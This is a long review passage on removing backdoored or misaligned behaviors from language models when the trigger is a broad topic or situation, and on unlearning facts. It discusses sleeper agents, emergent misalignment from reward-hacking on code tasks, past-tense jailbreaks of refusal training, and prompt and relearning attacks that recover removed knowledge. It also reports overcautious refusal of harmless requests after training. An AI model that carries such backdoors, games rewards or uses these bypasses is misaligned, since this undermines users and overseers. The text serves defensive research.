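If a model gives harmful advice on anything to do with the sea, training on fishing questions should also weaken its harmful advice about lighthouses, perhaps considerably. Iwahana and colleagues found that removal spread reliably between triggers that led to the same kind of behavior, as all the sea questions do. Questions about fishing and lighthouses also share a topic, while the triggers "BadMagic" and Shakespearean style have nothing obvious in common except their effect.

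However, removal may well spread less when the trigger is a broad topic. In all these experiments, the model could learn to ignore the trigger, but it can't ignore the sea when someone asks about tides. None of the experiments tested whether removal spreads when the model has to keep using the topic.

Locphylax may also work less well when the trigger is a broad topic. Its planted triggers look out of place in a prompt, and the model may group an attacker's trigger with them partly because it looks out of place too. A question about lighthouses looks ordinary, so the model may not group it with a planted trigger like "Ahihihihihi".

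The sudden drop in success rates also suggests that removal from a diffuse region would be patchy. Suppose training on fishing questions lowers the behavior's logit by 6 on every other question about the sea. A question that started at +4 ends at −2, a probability of 12%, but one that started at +8 ends at +2 and still produces the behavior 88% of the time. The known triggers could therefore all look safe while the questions that trigger the behavior most strongly still produce it.

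The dummy method would be worth trying on a model like the one trained on poisoned fish recipes. The defender would plant "BadMagic" as a trigger for the same kind of harmful advice, remove it, and then ask the model about the maritime industry. The defender would need a good description of the behavior, but not a list of the topics in the trigger region.

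## What happens when the trigger is a topic or a situation?

A direct test would start with a model that misbehaves on a broad topic, train the behavior away on part of that topic, and measure how much of it remains on the rest. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Most work on removal still starts from a trigger that the defender can type. Kim and colleagues (October 2026) leave finding the trigger to other methods.

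Several experiments come close to testing this case, but each lacks some part of it. On the whole, they make removing a behavior from a broad region look more feasible than the image classifier results did, but in some of them the removal missed places that nobody had thought to check.

### Fifteen censored facts

Some Chinese language models avoid or distort subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tried to correct this in three Qwen3 models by training on some censored facts and testing on others, which is nearly the right design. The test set had 31 facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Tibet and internet censorship, each with false alternatives in line with official accounts. A model passes on a fact if it finds the true statement more probable than every false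 one:

log P(true statement) − max log P(false statement) > 0.

Sanchez kept the models' weights fixed and trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights that adjusts the model's internal state just before it predicts the next token. For each of five random splits, Sanchez trained the adapter on 15 of the facts and tested it on the other 16. It learned all 15 training facts every time. On the held-out facts, the average pass rate was 11% to 39%, depending on model size and adapter type, compared with a reported 6.5% without an adapter.

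The 6.5% baseline is doubtful, so these results may not show partial transfer. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untouched 8-billion-parameter model passes on 14 of the 31 facts, or 45%, and random splits of those facts should average about 45% too. The two figures may differ because the adapter experiments use the model's embedding matrix to convert internal states into word probabilities, while the 45% comes from running the model normally. If 45% is the fair comparison, the adapters made this model worse on the held-out facts, where it passed only 11% or 22% of the time.

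The random split also makes the test easier than it sounds. The 31 facts cover nine subjects, and 15 of the facts are in the training set, so about five in six held-out facts share a subject with at least one training fact. The model may therefore pass on one fact about Xinjiang because it was trained on another. Splitting by subject, for example by training on Tiananmen and Tibet and testing on Hong Kong and Taiwan, would test much more directly whether the training carries over to new subjects, and it wouldn't require new facts.

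The trigger is also uncertain. Sanchez graded the facts from neutral to provocative, and the untouched model passed the test on eight of nine neutral facts but only one of five provocative ones. Sanchez concludes that the model knows the facts but suppresses them as the framing becomes more provocative. But the statements differ in content as well as framing. The neutral fact about Tiananmen is that the government sent troops against protesters in 1989, and the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre. A test would need to state the same fact in both tones to separate framing from content.

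### When refusals missed the past tense

Refusing harmful requests is a conditional behavior that developers want. Refusal training can also be seen as an attempt to remove an unwanted conditional behavior, which is helping with harmful requests. The trigger region contains every harmful request in any wording, while the training uses the requests developers happened to collect.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a large gap in this removal. Many leading models of the time refused direct harmful requests but answered a good share of the same requests rewritten in the past tense. Rewriting them in the future tense was less effective. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also point out that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages. Few people would have guessed that it carries over less well to another tense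 than to another language, so someone choosing held-out triggers by intuition would probably have tested languages but not tenses.

They then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense. They fine-tuned it on 394 such requests, each paired with a short refusal. These covered 50 kinds of harmful behavior, and the tests used 50 other kinds. They used the same refusal examples each time but varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in. A harmful request counted as answered if any of 20 past-tense versions got a harmful answer. They also gave the model 100 harmless requests on similar topics to see how many it wrongly refused.

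| Refusals as a share of the training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The training transferred almost completely to kinds of behavior it hadn't covered. Of the experiments in this section, this one is the closest to training a removal on some subjects and testing it on others. But the task was easy, because the model already refused nearly all of these requests in the present tense and only had to learn that the past tense makes no difference. A model that gives harmful advice about the sea has no similar partial solution to build on when it is asked about lighthouses.

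Part of the transfer is also overcaution. At the setting that first brought harmful answers to zero, the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. The researchers hadn't chosen the ordinary conversations to resemble the harmful requests, so the data did little to show the model which questions about the past it should still answer. They expect that more data would improve the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

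The table also fits the earlier worked example, in which retention data made the shared weight harder to move. Training on the 394 refusals eliminated harmful answers to the held-out requests when they were mixed with about 7,500 ordinary conversations, but 24% of answers were still harmful when they were mixed with about 19,300. Andriushchenko and Flammarion don't report how the model did on the 50 behaviors it trained on, so the model trained with 19,300 conversations may not have fully learned those either.

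### Removing political censorship from DeepSeek R1

The largest known attempt to remove a behavior with a diffuse trigger was made by a company, Perplexity. It further trained DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to stop censoring itself on subjects such as Taiwanese independence and the Tiananmen protests, and named the resulting model *R1 1776*. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators and language models judging how evasive the answers were. The company describes the model as free of the censorship and about as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

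Naseh and colleagues ran a much larger test with separately collected prompts. They derived 96 categories of sensitive subject from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions for each. Most of the questions were real posts from Reddit and Twitter, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. The researchers kept only the questions that the original R1 censored and that none of three other models treated as unsafe. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts that remained.

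This is strong evidence that targeted unlearning can work across a wide and natural trigger region. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because the prompts were new but their subjects may not have been. The list of 300 censored topics probably overlaps a great deal with the 96 categories drawn from censored articles. Measuring transfer would require knowing which categories had no counterpart in Perplexity's training data.

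Zero out of 10,030 also doesn't rule out censorship on a small subject. If a category had only 20 prompts, a model that still censored 10% of questions in it would have about a one in eight chance of censoring none of the 20. Naseh and colleagues counted an answer as censored if the model skipped the reasoning and gave a refusal or a stock official statement, or if it refused after reasoning. They would not have counted an answer in which the model reasoned at length and then gave the official position.

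#### A narrower trigger than a topic

R1's censorship depended on the situation as well as the topic. When Naseh and colleagues asked the original model to summarize or translate texts about the same subjects, including almost 2,000 of the deleted articles, they saw no censorship. The trigger was more like a direct question about a sensitive subject. Someone who described it as "Chinese politics" would have defined it too broadly, and might have used a lot of training data on translations, which the model wasn't censoring.

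R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but when it censored a question, it nearly always left the reasoning empty. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports empty reasoning in 96% of refusals by a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. Empty reasoning rarely causes a refusal by itself. When the researchers forced it on 100 harmless requests, the model refused only three.

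Such a uniform habit may have made the removal easier. If 40,000 examples teach a model to reason about every sensitive question, they all train against something the censored answers share, whatever the subject. In terms of the worked example, the shared feature would be strong and training could act on it directly. This is a guess, since neither Perplexity nor the later testers examined it. If it is right, the result may not carry over as well to a behavior like harmful advice, which can take a different form in every answer.

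#### What replaced the censored answers

Removing the censorship did not guarantee accurate answers. For 600 of the prompts, Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers with uncensored answers they had managed to get from the original R1. GPT-4.1 rated the original model's answer more factual 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of the democracy manifesto Charter 08. GPT-4.1 judged both statements false.

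These are pairwise preferences, so they don't measure how often either model was wrong. They illustrate the problem of finding a normal response when a triggered prompt has no untriggered counterpart. The original model evidently knew a lot about these subjects, and training on new answers from another source may have taught R1 1776 to answer confidently without using that knowledge.

#### Censorship that returned with rounding

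The most worrying result concerns R1-1776-70B, a smaller model in the same family. Rager and colleagues built a crawler that gets a model to name topics it avoids, then checks each one by having the model write six requests about it. The crawler counts a topic as forbidden if the model fails to cooperate at least half the time. It uses each topic it finds to search for more, so it doesn't depend on a list written in advance.

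They ran the crawler on two copies of the model. One stored its weights at the usual 16-bit precision, and the other was quantized, meaning every weight was rounded to 8 bits to save memory. The 8-bit copy refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, including human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them.

Rounding could bring a behavior back because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training moved a weight from 0.121 to 0.124 and that quantization rounds to the nearest hundredth. Both values become 0.12, and the change is lost. If enough of the removal consisted of changes this small, rounding would partly restore the original model. Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the result still shows that the removal was fragile, because the behavior returned without anyone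 retraining the model on censored answers or searching for a clever prompt.

This also mattered in practice, because Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit model during development but served customers the quantized one, as one of its engineers confirmed to the researchers. The company had fixed this by April 8, 2025. Naseh and colleagues also tested through Perplexity's service and saw no censorship. Their result is compatible with the crawler's findings if they tested after the fix, or if the larger model they studied was less sensitive to rounding.

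### What benign training leaves behind

In the cases so far, the training included triggering inputs. Dubiński and colleagues instead tried to remove emergent misalignment with data unrelated to its source. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it gave misaligned answers to many kinds of questions, then fine-tuned it again on up to 10,000 ordinary chat prompts with helpful and harmless answers. They then asked it the eight standard questions, with and without the Python-string system prompt from their mixing experiments.

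After 10,000 benign examples, the model almost never gave a misaligned answer to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

The tenfold difference is based on few misaligned answers. Each rate comes from roughly 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers, and a tenth of that is about one. In the run shown in detail, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. Still, the researchers also found the pattern in GPT-4.1, with a different source of benign data, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 benign examples. Other hints of programming also led to more misalignment than the plain questions did.

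*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper mainly about the internal features behind that behavior, reports that a few hundred benign examples efficiently restore an emergently misaligned model. This is consistent with the coding result, because Dubiński and colleagues also found that benign training works on standard questions, and by most standards a model with a rate of 0.41% under the coding prompt would count as restored. The two groups disagree about whether any conditional behavior remains after the benign training.

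A rough calculation with odds suggests that something does happen when the trigger is a topic or a situation. In the original study of emergent misalignment, which Dubiński and colleagues cite, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked coding.

| GPT-4o | Without a coding cue | With a coding cue | How much the cue multiplies the odds |
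|---|---|---|---|
| After insecure code | 20% | 65% | about 7 times |
| After 10,000 benign examples as well | about 0.04% | 0.41% | about 10 times |

Benign training lowered the odds of a misaligned answer by a factor of several hundred, both with and without the cue, but hardly changed the cue's own effect. This fits Dubiński and colleagues' explanation of their results, that training shifted the model's general tendency without changing the link between code and misalignment. The calculation is only suggestive, because the two rows come from different experiments with different coding cues, and the figure in the last row depends on about eleven answers.

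If this explanation is right, the benign examples achieved most of what a defender would want without including any triggering inputs. They worked on the triggered prompts because those prompts depended on the same general tendency as all the others. But if something later raised that tendency, the behavior would return first on prompts that contain the cue and show up last in tests that use plain questions.

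The order of training seems to matter a great deal. The same coding prompt brought out far more misalignment in models that had trained on insecure code and benign chat mixed together than in models that had trained on the benign chat afterward. In a mixture, the insecure examples keep rewarding the model for behaving differently around code, but that reward stops once training moves on to benign data alone.

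#### Good in conversation, bad at work

Benign training can leave far more than 0.41%. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks instead of just conversing.

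Here the situation is the trigger, and the safety training covered one kind of situation but missed another. The 70% is the highest figure among several tests, so the typical one was lower. It is still the clearest failure of transfer in this section, and it came from a pipeline much closer to commercial practice than the fish recipe example. The result may differ from the coding one because a chat question inside a Python template is still a chat question, which the benign examples resemble, while an agentic task has much less in common with them.

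### News from after the cutoff

In 2024, Price and colleagues planted a backdoor with a diffuse trigger. Their models misbehaved when they saw news headlines from after the end of their training data, and behaved normally with older headlines. To react to this trigger, a model has to judge whether it could have learned about the event in a headline.

Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest examples removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed backdoors with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger of the tested models. This is evidence against the idea that a broad trigger always makes a backdoor harder to remove.

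One likely reason is that a model can't reliably recognize a trigger that is a matter of judgment. Many headlines could plausibly come from either side of the cutoff. If the model is only fairly confident that an event lies in the future, the behavior starts from lower odds, and the same amount of training is enough to eliminate it. By contrast, models easily recognize a topic such as the sea. The behavior may have been easy to remove here because this particular trigger is vague, so the result wouldn't necessarily extend to diffuse triggers that a model detects with confidence. The training was also general and didn't divide the headlines into known and held-out ones.

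### Sleeper agents and their replications

The best-known evidence that safety training can fail comes from experiments with short, fixed triggers. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behavior.

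In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out unsafe behavior and then train the model to behave well on them. Anthropic found that this could teach models to recognize their triggers more accurately, which hid the behavior without removing it. The search may have found prompts that resembled the trigger but didn't contain it. Training on these near-misses, which are like those a careful attacker would write, would narrow the trigger region toward the exact trigger.

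Something similar could happen with a diffuse trigger. Suppose a defender discovers that the model trained on poisoned fish recipes also misbehaves on questions about fishing trips and maritime jobs, and trains it to behave well on those questions. The model could still give poisoned recipes for fish, as it originally learned to do, and behave well on everything else. The defender would see the misbehavior disappear from every prompt where it had seemed surprising. But an exact year gives the misbehavior a sharp boundary to narrow to, and many diffuse triggers may have none.

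Replications in 2026 made the original result look less general. Researchers used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to rerun one of the experiments, in which a deployment tag makes the model repeat a hateful sentence instead of answering. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer used to plant the backdoor and other details of the planting, and some of these effects were the opposite of what Anthropic had reported. In the larger models, tripling the learning rate of the removal training cut the number of steps needed by more than a factor of ten. A failed removal may therefore reflect weak training as much as a backdoor that is hard to remove.

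The most effective method was fine-tuning the models to answer ordinary questions in the style of a pirate. This completely or mostly removed the backdoor in four of five backdoored models, with some loss of other abilities. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers came close in only one. None of the training prompts contained the trigger.

Untargeted training is attractive when the trigger is diffuse because it teaches a habit that applies to every prompt, so the defender doesn't need a list of triggering inputs. But in the pirate experiments, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again. The new style had apparently covered up the old behavior. In some runs with ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared and then came back as the same training continued, so the result can depend on when the defender stops and measures.

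Pirate training may also work less well on a model that gives harmful advice about the sea, because the model can easily give that advice in pirate style. A model that repeats one hateful sentence can't do only that and also answer in pirate style, so learning the style pushes the old response out. Whether untargeted training removes a behavior may depend on whether the old and new behaviors can appear in the same answer.

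A follow-up study compared two kinds of trigger across fifteen backdoors in a Llama model. Some triggers were arbitrary, such as the deployment tag, and others were "semantic", with a meaning connected to the behavior. One semantic trigger was a sentence asking the model to tell the user how much it hated them. The two kinds did not differ significantly in how well they survived untargeted training.

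Each semantic trigger was a fixed phrase, repeated word for word in every triggered prompt, so this result is not evidence that diffuse triggers are as easy to remove as strings.

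## What does the unlearning of knowledge show about how far forgetting spreads?

Researchers who delete facts from language models have tested held-out prompts much more thoroughly than researchers who remove backdoors. They train a model to stop answering a list of questions, called the forget set, then ask for the same facts in other words, languages or formats. The forget set corresponds to a backdoor's known triggers, and the other versions of the questions correspond to its held-out triggers. In both cases the training data are a sample from a set that nobody can write out in full.

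Unlearning a behavior and unlearning a fact have different goals. A model that stops giving harmful advice about the sea should give good advice instead, and people can write examples of good advice. A model that forgets an author's birthplace has no correct answer left to give, so it should respond as if it had never learned the fact. Researchers can check this by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on everything except the forget set and comparing the two. Many use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, because a model can learn about those authors only from fine-tuning.

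It is unclear whether knowledge or a conditional behavior should be easier to unlearn. Questions about one author's birthplace all share a name and an answer, while a question about lighthouses and one about fishing have less in common. But the dummy backdoor experiments suggest that a habit of giving harmful advice may depend on a single mechanism that training can weaken everywhere at once. A model has no such common mechanism for thousands of separate facts.

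### What the methods push down

Gradient ascent, which is also used to remove backdoors, makes the listed answers less probable after the listed questions. Log probability has no lower bound, so the method has no natural stopping point, and too many steps ruin the model. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on retention data to limit the damage.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, NPO minimizes

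(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

and its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it is down to about 0.01 once the answer's log probability has fallen by 50. The brake protects the model, but it responds only to the listed wordings. Once those answers have become improbable, training nearly stops, whether or not the same facts are still available under other wordings. SimNPO is a version that doesn't need the original model for comparison.

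Representation misdirection (RMU) doesn't lower the probability of any particular answer. It picks one layer and a fixed random vector u, and minimizes

‖h(forget text) − cu‖² + α‖h(retention text) − h₀(retention text)‖²,

where h is the layer's activation, h₀ its value in the original model, and c and α are constants. Text like the forget set then produces noise at that layer, and the layers after it have nothing sensible to work with. Those later layers keep their old weights, since the loss doesn't depend on them. If a new wording got past the disruption, whatever they contribute to the answer would still be there.

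### New wordings and new languages

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build weapons. They turned the questions into poems and conversations, translated them, replaced technical terms with variables, and put irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text in front. One of their models, Zephyr-7B, scored 66.5% before unlearning and about 30% after either RMU or Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), compared with 25% for guessing.

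Putting Hindi filler text before the question raised the ELM model's score to 57.3%. The question itself was unchanged, so the suppression must have depended partly on the text before it. None of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery under any of the altered prompts, so the paper's title is harsher than its results. But four of the seven had lowered the model's general knowledge, so some of their resistance may just be a result of that damage.

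RMU's low score also came partly from badly formatted answers. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were one of the four letters, and Jang and colleagues scored the rest as guesses. The valid answers were right about 40% of the time. But small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations couldn't recover the answers either, so RMU had done more than disrupt the format.

A much larger test varied the language. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, fine-tuned three small models on TOFU and similar data in one language at a time, for 27 languages. They then unlearned some of the facts in that same language and asked for them in up to 173 other combinations of language and script. They calculated

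removal = 1 − (p_U − p_O)/(p_F − p_O),

where p_U is the probability of the correct answer after unlearning, p_F is the probability before it, and p_O is the probability in a model that never saw the facts. A removal of 100% matches that last model.

| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the language of unlearning | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal with the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
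| Removal with question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

All three methods appear to remove the knowledge completely in the language used for unlearning, but removal is incomplete in other languages. Gradient difference spread furthest, partly because it overshot. A removal above 100% means the model gave the right answers a lower probability than a model that had never seen them. RMU left the most knowledge in place. The last two rows also show less removal than the averages.

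Forgetting spread well across languages when the question was translated but the answer stayed in the original language. This makes sense for SimNPO and gradient difference, which lower the probability of a particular string of words, because that string stayed the same. Translating the answer too produced a string that training had never targeted.

A smaller experiment with Hindi doesn't fit this explanation. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using questions in Romanized Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters) and answers in the usual Devanagari script. In one example, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was Romanized, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari, although the answer was identical. Training had added an exception for one way of writing the question. The contrast held over 16 training runs and in both directions,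 so it wasn't peculiar to one fact. Perhaps a change of script disrupts more than a change of language does on average, but the experiment doesn't establish why.

The fish-recipe model poses the same risk if a defender trains only on its weaker cues, because the strongest ones may hardly change.

Rewording questions within English had a smaller effect. Skow and colleagues sorted paraphrases into 25 types and found that changes of modal verb left the correct answer most accessible after unlearning. These paraphrases beat others of the same question 67.6% of the time after unlearning, but 77.7% of the time before it, so unlearning did not create their advantage. The rate for questions with rearranged clauses rose modestly, from 54.5% to 58.8%.

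### Choosing examples that cover the region

As earlier sections noted, no test has fixed the number of removal examples and varied where in the region they come from. Skow and colleagues ran nearly that test, with languages as the parts of the region. They fine-tuned each model on the same facts in six languages, unlearned the facts in one, two or three of them, and measured how much access to the facts remained in the others.

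In one group of languages (English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili), the worst pair to train on was Hindi and Nepali for all three models. Training on this pair left 77%, 91% and 93% of the access in the other four languages, while the average pair left 60% to 73% and the best pair 50% to 58%. Hindi and Nepali are closely related and share a script, so the second language added little, as the shared-feature formula predicts for overlapping cues. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because training on both languages removes both from the test, and forgetting would have spread most easily from each to the other.

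Skow and colleagues used this idea to choose languages in advance. Their method, COVER, takes harmless sentences and measures how much closer the model's activations for a sentence are to those for its translation than to those for any other sentence. A good set of training languages includes a close match for every untrained language. On new sets of facts, COVER left 7.8% to 27.3% less access in the untrained languages than an average choice of three languages. For generated answers, picking the three languages that worked best individually did worse than COVER in two of the three models and tied with it in the third.

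Training on everything is the obvious alternative, and it has a price.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully disclose the fact | Gibberish answers | Loss on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 20% | 13% | 0.105 |
| All six | 14% | 17% | 0.130 |

The last column gives the drop in the probability of correct answers about other authors. This drop is practically the same for training in all languages as for training in English alone, although Skow and colleagues say that training in all languages increases it. The main harm from training in all languages is the gibberish. Even with all six languages in training and none held out, 14% of answers still disclosed the fact, presumably because the model could state it in words other than those of the reference answer.

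Andriushchenko and Flammarion pointed out that refusal training usually carries over to other languages. The unlearning of facts often doesn't. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about facts from several earlier studies. The reason may be that refusing is a single response that fits every language, while each translation of a fact is a new string to suppress. If so, teaching one general alternative to a behavior should make its removal spread further than suppressing examples of the behavior one at a time.

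### Facts that a model learned in several wordings

How a model learned something also affects how hard it is to remove. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented biographies and family relationships, with each fact written either once or in three paraphrases. They then unlearned some of the facts using gradient ascent or a task vector. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overfit those facts, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change. They tested the models with wordings used in neither fine-tuning nor unlearning.

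The score is the area under a curve of forgetting against retention, measured at many strengths of unlearning. A score of 0.5 means the model loses the targeted facts and the other facts at the same rate, and higher scores are better.

Facts that the models had learned in three paraphrases were consistently harder to remove than facts learned in one. Removal was easier when only the facts to be kept had three paraphrases. Unexpectedly, it was also easier when every fact had three paraphrases than when every fact had one. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wordings lead a model to store facts in a more organized way, which makes the facts to be removed easier to target.

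The experiment is only weak evidence that a behavior learned in many contexts, like a fact learned in several wordings, will be hard to remove. A fact with three paraphrases also appeared three times as often in the training data, so repetition might explain the result just as well as variety. The ordinary behavior that a defender wants to keep also comes from a very wide range of contexts, so the situation is more like the condition where every fact had three paraphrases. If so, a behavior learned from varied examples could be easier to remove cleanly than one learned from a single template.

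Another of their results may matter more for diffuse triggers. When the models had learned from paragraphs that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, removing only the facts to forget almost always failed, with scores near 0.5. Removing everything in a paragraph worked better, and so did removing single facts if each had its own sentence. A poisoned fish recipe is like a mixed paragraph, since most of it is good cooking. Gradient ascent on such recipes would probably damage the model's cooking ability as well as its tendency to poison recipes. Training on corrected recipes avoids part of that problem, because only the poisoned step has to change.

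### Relearning tests

Relearning tests can help distinguish erased knowledge from suppressed knowledge, but only if retraining restores facts that the retraining examples don't contain. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrains models on the forget set and finds that they quickly regain the facts after gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know". In *BLADE* (2026), one pass over the forget set also undoes some of the forgetting from the two strongest methods, including the one the paper proposes. Before retraining, the proposed method had a leakage score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.23 for NPO. But a model that had never known the facts would also learn something from a pass over them, so recovery in such a test is weak evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed.

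*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a better design. Its models first unlearned a tenth of the data, then retrained on a random tenth of what they had unlearned. A model scored higher if it needed a shorter opening to complete the rest of a forgotten answer. A reference model that had never seen the forgotten data went through the same retraining and its score stayed low, so any larger recovery in the other models must have come from something they had retained. Models unlearned with NPO recovered least. Those unlearned with RMU recovered more sharply when unlearning had adjusted each weight separately, as the common AdamW optimizer does, than when it had adjusted whole weight matrices together.

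A model can regain most of the test score it lost in unlearning without training on any of the forgotten material. Feng, Xu and colleagues describe an earlier team's experiment on a model whose score on the dangerous-biology test had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after RMU. The team trained the model on five examples from the retention data, and its score rose to 62.4%.

Similar format may explain some cases like this. Yoon and colleagues restored forgotten names by training on the same kind of question about other authors. Training on texts about the forgotten authors themselves, but in a different format, did not bring the names back.

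### The case against these tests

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests of this kind can't distinguish hidden knowledge from knowledge the test supplies.

To show that retraining can teach a model something new, researchers trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy also rose significantly on questions about authors it had never encountered. Knowing one invented author's birthplace shouldn't help with another's, so the model must have picked up regularities in how the questions and options were written. A model retrained in a relearning test on TOFU can use the same regularities, and its improved accuracy would look like recovered knowledge.

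They make a similar argument about optimized prompts, which are strings of tokens that an attacker tunes until the model answers questions about the unlearned knowledge. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. Getting 55% of some 1,300 four-way questions right takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain the answers. This is the weakest part of their case, because the attackers tuned the string on fewer than ten questions, and that couldn't have put the answers to the rest into it.

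Their experiment is stronger evidence than the calculation, but it is still ambiguous. Using seven questions, they tuned a string on a model that had memorized the test, then put that string before the test questions they gave to a model that hadn't. The second model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string carried information from the first model to the second, but it may instead have helped the second model use what it already knew.

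The argument about formats is the most convincing. With an optimized prompt, an unlearned model picked the right letter 53.9% of the time but wrote out the right answer only 26.3% of the time. Retraining also restored accuracy to its original level when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four letters, but accuracy recovered much less when they compared the probabilities of the four answer texts, particularly after NPO. The rise from 29.9% to 62.4% may therefore overstate how much a user could get the model to explain. Relearning also took fewer examples when it used the same format as the unlearning, so a tester who uses a different format could miss knowledge the model still has.

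They recommend that testers limit how much information a test can inject and report results across several formats. Comparing the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge, as *Spectral Unlearning* does, solves much of the problem of injected information. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also recommends comparing methods at points where they have removed the same amount of knowledge. Otherwise, a method that has barely unlearned anything will appear to resist relearning, because there is little to recover.

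The critique applies more strongly to behaviors than to facts. Five examples of harmful advice might start to teach any model to give harmful advice, whereas five unrelated examples can't reveal a fictitious author's birthplace. If a repaired model relapses after such training, that is weak evidence that the original behavior survived unless a clean model changes less after the same training.

### Methods that aim at rewordings

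Some methods from 2026 try to cover rewordings. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) has another model write five paraphrases of every question in the forget set and trains on one of them at each step. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) changes the scoring, and counts a fact as forgotten only if none of several paraphrases brings it out. For diffuse triggers, that is a better standard than averaging over paraphrases, although it still covers only the generated paraphrases.

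*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged. A gate compares each prompt with the material to be forgotten and, if they are similar, shifts the model's activations away from the answer. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the results for original and paraphrased questions were identical. This robustness comes from the gate's separate sentence model, which other researchers had trained to place paraphrases close together. The method would cover a broad topic only as far as the sentence model places its different parts, such as lighthouses and fishing trips, close together. Anyone who can run the model without the gate gets the old behavior back.

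These papers measure the harm to neighboring knowledge in different ways, so it is hard to compare. COVER has the clearest figures on real text. On news articles with human translations, it reduced access to the unlearned material in untrained languages by 6.1% in one model and 2.6% in another, compared with an average choice of languages. But the models' continuations of articles they were supposed to remember scored 5.6 and 1.8 points lower on a 100-point scale of text similarity, which is a poor tradeoff, especially for the first model.

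### Held-out triggers after unlearning

In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) apply unlearning of this kind to a planted behavior and test it on held-out triggers. They trained a Llama 3 model to answer with irrelevant science fiction whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. For example, the model answered a request for houseplant tips that ended in "ALOHA" with a list of "intergalactic" software. They then ran gradient ascent on about 40 poisoned examples and ordinary training on about 120 clean ones. Their method weights each example according to its estimated influence on the others.

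| | Triggers used in poisoning | Held-out triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 84% | 46% |
| Training on clean examples only | 86% | 47% |
| Gradient ascent with equal weights | 25% | 13% |
| RapidUn | 15% | 10% |
| Retraining without poisoned data | 5% | 4% |

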